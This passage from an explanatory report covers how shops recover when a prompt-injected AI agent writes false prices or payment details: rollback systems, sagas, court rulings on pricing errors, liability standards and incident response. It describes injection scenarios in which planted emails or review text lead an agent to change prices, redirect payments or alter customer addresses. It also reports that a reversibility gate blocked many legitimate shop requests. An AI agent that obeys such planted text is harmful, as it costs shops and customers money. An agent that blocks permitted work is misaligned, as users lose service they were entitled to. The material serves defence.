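POLAR goes further and blocks any change that it can't find a way to reverse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had a person write down, for each tool, which other tool undoes it and how completely. When an agent proposes an action, ordinary code puts together the steps that would reverse it and scores each step between 0 and 1. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

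score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

POLAR refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. Suppose undoing a request takes an exact reversal, which scores 1, and a cancellation with a fee, which scores 0.7. The overall score is 0.7, so the agent can't go ahead.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Airline scores rose for four of the six models, but shop scores fell for five. gpt-oss-120B's shop score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Much of a shop's ordinary work is hard to reverse, so a strict rule will probably block many legitimate customer requests.

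The task scores don't measure prevented harm, and POLAR's own score doesn't measure whether an action is right. Changing a price to a false one would pass easily, because another price update reverses it exactly.

### Deciding when to roll back

Several systems automatically undo an agent's work when a run goes wrong, so they need a signal that it has. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system for agents that look after cloud computing services. It divides repairs into limited groups of actions and saves the state before each group, and a separate agent records what the others did. STRATUS measures how serious the fault is and keeps or reverses each group depending on the result. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, counts this among the safety properties that let operators roll back an agent's actions, but finds that the evidence for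 such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

A measure like this suits a broken server. In a shop, the most obvious measure, sales, might be misleading, because a kettle wrongly priced at 2.00 produces a day of record sales. The profit on each order, calculated using the cost on the last paid invoice, would be a better signal.

Atomix relies on failures instead. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix treats the four steps as one group:

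1. The bookings go out immediately, because the agent can cancel them. The email waits.
2. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the group, so the agent can add nothing more.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings is still under way.
4. It then sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. If the flight had failed, it would have cancelled the other bookings in reverse order and discarded the email.

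Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix by running an agent on simulated shop tasks in which every tool call had a 30% chance of some fault. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks correctly without leaving behind unwanted changes such as a duplicate order. Most other methods succeeded on 0% to 7% of tasks. Returning to a saved checkpoint and trying again did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30.

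In 500 cases where the agent should not have sent an email, Atomix let none through, the checkpoint method let through 200, and a method that acts first and compensates afterwards let through 400. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. But Atomix depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 unwanted emails got out.

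Atomix also cancels a group if another agent has changed a record the group relied on, which prevents some later-writer conflicts. But it detects only changes that pass through it, so it would miss a clerk's price edits in the catalogue's own screen unless the shop connected that screen too.

When an injected agent enters a cost of 1.43, no fault or conflict occurs. The call succeeds, so Atomix would accept it as final. Companies can add their own check to the last step, such as a price floor. If a false value is within the permitted range, it will usually have to be caught by a person or a later comparison with an invoice, perhaps weeks after the run has ended. By then, only the log and the old copies can help restore the correct value.

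Restoring the agent is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have carried out again. They also warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. The shop therefore has to stop the agent and remove the false email from its mailbox before restoring any prices.

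There is much less research on recovery than on what agents can remember and do. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any way to roll back, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded after data had gone bad, or what it cost. They don't claim to cover the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on recovery, so they are unlikely to have understated its share by much. Some of the 27 offer ways to correct an agent's stored facts, others to reverse a half-finished task, and the fewest to undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

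## Orders, payments and messages that a database restore does not undo

After a clerk restores the kettle's price to 19.99, the shop still has 500 orders at 2.00. Those records accurately show what the customers agreed to pay, so changing them to 19.99 would falsify them. The shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase.

What the shop can do depends on what has already left its systems:

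| What happened | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepted an order at 2.00 | Cancel it and refund the customer | A customer with a legal claim |
| A courier delivered the kettle | Ask for it back at the shop's expense, or for the rest of the price | Customers who refuse or don't reply |
| The shop paid 40,000 into an attacker's account | Ask the bank to recall the transfer | Often the whole loss, with the real supplier still unpaid |
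| Password reset links went to an attacker's address | Cancel the links and secure the accounts | Whatever the attacker has already read |
| Restocking software ordered too many kettles | Cancel the purchase before the supplier ships it | A cancellation fee, or a full storeroom |
| A rival copied the false price | None | The rival's losses |

Most of these actions become more expensive with time. If the shop cancels an order that is still in the warehouse, it pays a card fee and loses some goodwill, but it loses 12.28 on a kettle that a customer has received and won't return.

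### Sagas, and where the pairing fails

Database researchers worked on a related problem long before there were agents. A database may lock the records that a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so if one lasts for hours, everyone else has to wait. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such work into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. For each step T, the programmer also writes a compensating step C. The last step doesn't need one, since the saga is complete once it succeeds. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

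- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything works
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the saga fails after step j

A kettle order could have four steps: reserve the kettle, charge the card, book the courier and send the confirmation. If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the card and then releases the kettle by adding one to the current stock figure. It doesn't restore the earlier figure, because other customers may have bought kettles in the meantime.

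Sagas, like Atomix, start compensating only when a step fails, and no step fails in a price attack. The shop therefore has to decide afterwards which orders to reverse. The time of the order is a poor guide, because the marketplace kept selling at 2.00 for 45 minutes after the clerk corrected the catalogue. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the stored information that authorised them. For the shop, that means saving a reference with each order to the price edit it relied on.

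The compensating step can also lose money. If the refund program takes the kettle's price from the catalogue, which is now correct, it pays 19.99 to each customer who paid 2.00. The shop loses 8,995 over 500 refunds, more than it lost in the attack. The program therefore has to read the amount from the original payment. It also has to avoid paying twice after a crash. If it stops after sending a refund but before recording it, it may send the refund again when it restarts, unless the payment company rejects a second refund with the same reference.

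A saga's steps are visible to others as soon as they finish, so people can act on a result that the system later reverses. If a rival has cut its own price to 1.99 in response, the shop's software cannot reverse that cut. Some compensating steps need the customer's agreement. The customer has to send the kettle back, and if they have a valid contract they may be entitled to keep it at 2.00, so whether the shop can cancel the sale becomes a legal question.

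### Printers for S$66

No published ruling appears to deal with a price that an outsider set by manipulating an AI agent. But courts have ruled on wrong prices caused by human error and faulty software, and their reasoning gives some idea of how such a case might go.

In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2005, an employee of a related company accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on three websites while working on a training template. He made the change on 8 January 2003, and the seller's staff didn't notice until a customer asked about the price on the morning of 13 January. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The seller refused to deliver any, and six buyers, who had ordered 1,606 between them, sued.

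The seller's system had recorded each order as a "successful transaction" and emailed a confirmation. Neither side disputed that this would normally form a contract, even though no employee had looked at the orders. The buyers lost because they knew about the mistake. The court held that a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other party actually knows it.

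Few buyers admit they knew a price was a mistake, so the court inferred it from what they did. One buyer asked a friend how the deal could be so good, and ordered 100 printers even though the friend said the posted price was probably wrong. Others looked up the normal price before ordering, and one of them ordered 760 printers in the middle of the night, expecting a profit of more than a million dollars. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake also counts as knowledge. But the court rejected the trial judge's view that it was enough that a reasonable person would have noticed the mistake. For those cases it left only a narrower remedy in equity, the more flexible branch of the law, which also requires some improper conduct by the buyer.

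Someone who looks up the kettle's usual price and then orders 50 at 2.00 would probably lose in the same way. A customer who orders one could argue that the price looked like a clearance offer. That argument might be stronger if one of the shop's other agents had put the kettle in the newsletter as the week's biggest price cut and another had confirmed the price in a chat. With a 3% cut, no buyer has any reason to suspect a mistake, so the orders stand. In the earlier example of a small cut that lasted 30 days, the shop would have no grounds in Singapore to recover any of the $259,200.

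### A notebook for €245

The German rule doesn't depend on what the buyer knew. In a 2005 Federal Court of Justice case (Ackermann, 2013), a shop employee priced a notebook computer at €2,650 and typed the figure into the stock system. Software corrupted the figure while copying it to the website's database, so the site showed €245. When a customer ordered one, the shop's system automatically replied that the shipping department was processing the order, and the notebook arrived a few days later with an invoice for €245.

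The court treated the web page as an invitation to make offers, the customer's order as an offer, and the automatic message that the order was being processed as the shop's acceptance. This formed a contract, but the shop could rescind it. The court saw no difference between an employee who mistypes a price and software that garbles a correctly typed price. In its view, the mistake on the website was still in effect when the system accepted the order.

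In a second case, in 2009, the same court reached the opposite result. The case concerned securities linked to the price of gold, whose terms gave a ratio of 1.0 instead of 0.1, making them ten times as expensive for the issuer. The issuer's trader had forgotten to enter the ratio, and staff at another firm filled in the figure used for silver. They typed the figure they intended but had chosen it for a mistaken reason, and German law doesn't let a party rescind for that kind of error.

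Judging by the two cases, the outcome for the kitchen shop could depend on the type of injection. If a manager has set the kettle's price at 19.99 and an instruction in a review makes the agent overwrite it with 0.01, the shop can argue that software corrupted its price, as in the notebook case. Task tampering looks more like the gold case. The agent entered the cost of 1.43 from the price list, and the pricing program correctly added 40%. Each step worked as intended, but the cost was false, so a German court might well refuse to let the shop rescind.

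Ackermann adds an argument that could hurt the shop in both situations. He thinks a company that divides its work among people and programs should be no better or worse off than a person who does everything alone, so the company should bear the risks that arise from how it organises its work. The notebook shop passed this test because the software would have corrupted the price even if one person had done all the work. A shop whose agent can rewrite prices after reading strangers' emails is harder to excuse, since it chose that arrangement and could have limited what the agent could change.

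Under German law, a seller who rescinds a contract because of a mistake must do so without undue delay and compensate a buyer who relied on the contract and had no reason to notice the mistake.

The wording of an automatic message can also affect whether a shop has accepted an order. In a case before the OLG Düsseldorf, a higher regional court, a shop had listed generators at €24 each plus tax, although it said it paid €2,642 for them. An insulation company that had no use for generators recognised the mistake and ordered ten to resell. The shop's system replied with an email headed "order confirmation". The court found that the shop had accepted the order because of that heading and the text that followed. A plain notice of receipt would usually not have been an acceptance.

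The company still didn't get its generators, because the court held that demanding them while knowing about the mistake was contrary to good faith. However, the shop's cancellation email had blamed a "system fault" without mentioning the price, and the company argued that this didn't amount to rescinding for a mistake. The lower court had rejected that argument, but a clearer email would have avoided it.

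As a simple precaution, the kitchen shop can use its automatic email only to acknowledge that it has received the order. It can then accept the order when it ships the goods, after a program has compared the price with the last paid invoice. To undo an order it hasn't accepted, the shop only has to return any payment.

### When reversing the trades is the breach

Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, learned that being able to reverse a transaction does not give a company the right to do so. In April 2017, a fault on its platform cut off its own quoting program from outside market prices, and few offers remained on the exchange. The platform's software then automatically closed some customers' loss-making positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price it could find.

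The sellers included B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it had too little market data. The normal rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, about 250 times the ether's market value, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

B2C2 sued, and in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract, which said that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, as the printer sales had been, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, which always produced the same output from the same input. He had not written it to exploit other people's mistakes. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any trader seeing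 these prices would have recognised a serious error at once.

A shop that cancels 500 orders with one command could be breaking 500 contracts. If the contract is valid, a customer who paid 2.00 for a kettle and then buys the same one elsewhere for 19.99 can claim the difference of 17.99 on top of the 2.00 refund. The shop can reduce this risk by reserving the right in its terms to cancel orders with obvious pricing errors, though consumer law may limit such a clause.

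The ruling also matters when the buyer is a program, as may have happened with the seller who lost 30 units in a minute. A bot that reorders kettles whenever stock runs low resembles B2C2's program, but the programmer of a bot that buys anything listed at 90% below its usual price may well have had pricing errors in mind. The majority's test suits programs with fixed rules, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to a buyer's AI agent, whose choices nobody wrote down in advance.

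### A model law for automated contracts

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. As a starting point, it attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system, even if the result is surprising, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under this rule, the shop couldn't say that the agent, rather than the shop, had offered the kettle at 2.00.

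Its rule on unexpected actions gives the shop some protection. The other party can't rely on an action the shop could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the shop didn't expect it. This knowledge requirement is easier for the shop to meet than the common-law test in Singapore, which requires actual knowledge.

The first condition might be the harder one to meet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly told companies to plan for successful injections. A buyer's lawyer could argue that a shop that ignored this advice should have expected its agent to write a false price eventually. A shop with a price floor that failed for some unforeseen reason would have a better answer to that argument.

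### Who bears the loss

In all of these cases, the customer's dispute was first with the company that ran the system. The shop can then try to recover its loss from others. The impostor who sent the false price list owes it compensation in principle, but the shop would have to find them. A claim against the agent's supplier depends on the contract and on whether the supplier or the shop decided that the agent could edit prices.

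Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports a proposal for settling in advance who repays a user when an agent loses their money. If an agent asked to exchange $10,000 loses it on an unauthorised bet, Lichtenberg writes, nobody currently has to pay the user back. This overstates the law, since contracts and ordinary liability rules still apply, but the user can't count on a quick or certain refund.

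Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies published the proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, in April 2026. It has three layers:

- An escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone verifies the work.
- A provider whose agent needs access to a user's money first posts collateral.
- An underwriter can, for a premium, promise to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

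Escrow suits jobs such as writing a report, where the user can check the result before paying. It would do little for the shop, because if a supplier charges 300 a month for the agent, withholding the fee covers a small part of a loss of about 6,000. The shop would need the collateral or the underwriter.

The researchers acknowledge that the main obstacle is pricing the risk. An underwriter would need to know how often attackers try to plant false values, how often they succeed, and how long the errors last, and there is little data on any of these from real companies. T54 Labs, one of the two companies behind the proposal, also hosts the standard and has an interest in its adoption. The standard covers only the agent's user, so the rival and the customer whose order the shop cancelled would need some other remedy.

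### The order of response

Suppose a clerk notices the kettle at 2.00 at 9:30 on Tuesday. The natural reaction is to correct the price, but if that takes 20 minutes, the 9:45 feed carries the false price to the marketplace. A better order is:

1. **Stop the writes.** Suspend the agent's account and any other agent that can pass it work. Keep a copy of the planted email as evidence, then take it out of the mailbox the agent reads.
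2. **Stop the feeds.** Pause the marketplace and advertising feeds, the newsletter, restocking orders and supplier payments. If a channel already shows the false price, take the product off sale there.
3. **Hold the unshipped orders.** Stop the warehouse, the confirmation emails and any card charges that haven't gone through. Don't cancel anything yet, because some buyers may be entitled to their goods.
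4. **Restore the data.** Write back the correct values without erasing later edits by staff, rerun the programs that used the false ones, and restart the feeds after checking what they will send.
5. **Contact customers and counterparties.** Tell them which price was wrong, what it should have been, and what the shop proposes.

If a payment went to a false bank account, someone should phone the bank immediately, while colleagues work through the other steps, because a recall is more likely to work before the attacker moves the money. Other messages can usually wait until the data is right. If the attack also replaced customers' email addresses with the attacker's, an apology sent before they are corrected would go to the attacker.

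The delay should be hours rather than weeks. The Singapore printer seller told its buyers the day after it found the mistake, and the Düsseldorf shop cancelled the day after the order. Sellers hit by the RepricerExpress error found that orders were still leaving the warehouse days later, so in step 3 someone also needs to confirm that dispatch has stopped.

The shop then has to decide which orders to honour. It could cancel orders from people who clearly exploited the error and send everyone else one kettle at 2.00. If 200 customers ordered the 500 kettles and all of them qualify, this costs 200 × 12.28 = 2,456, compared with 6,140 for honouring every order. It also avoids arguing with 200 people about whether they knew the price was wrong when they ordered.

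The shop needs evidence of the price it intended for each order it contests. The notebook seller could show that an employee had entered €2,650. The generator shop claimed only an unspecified "faulty online input", and the buyer objected that it never explained how the price came about. The log of the agent's writes would show this, as long as nobody overwrites the log during the restore.
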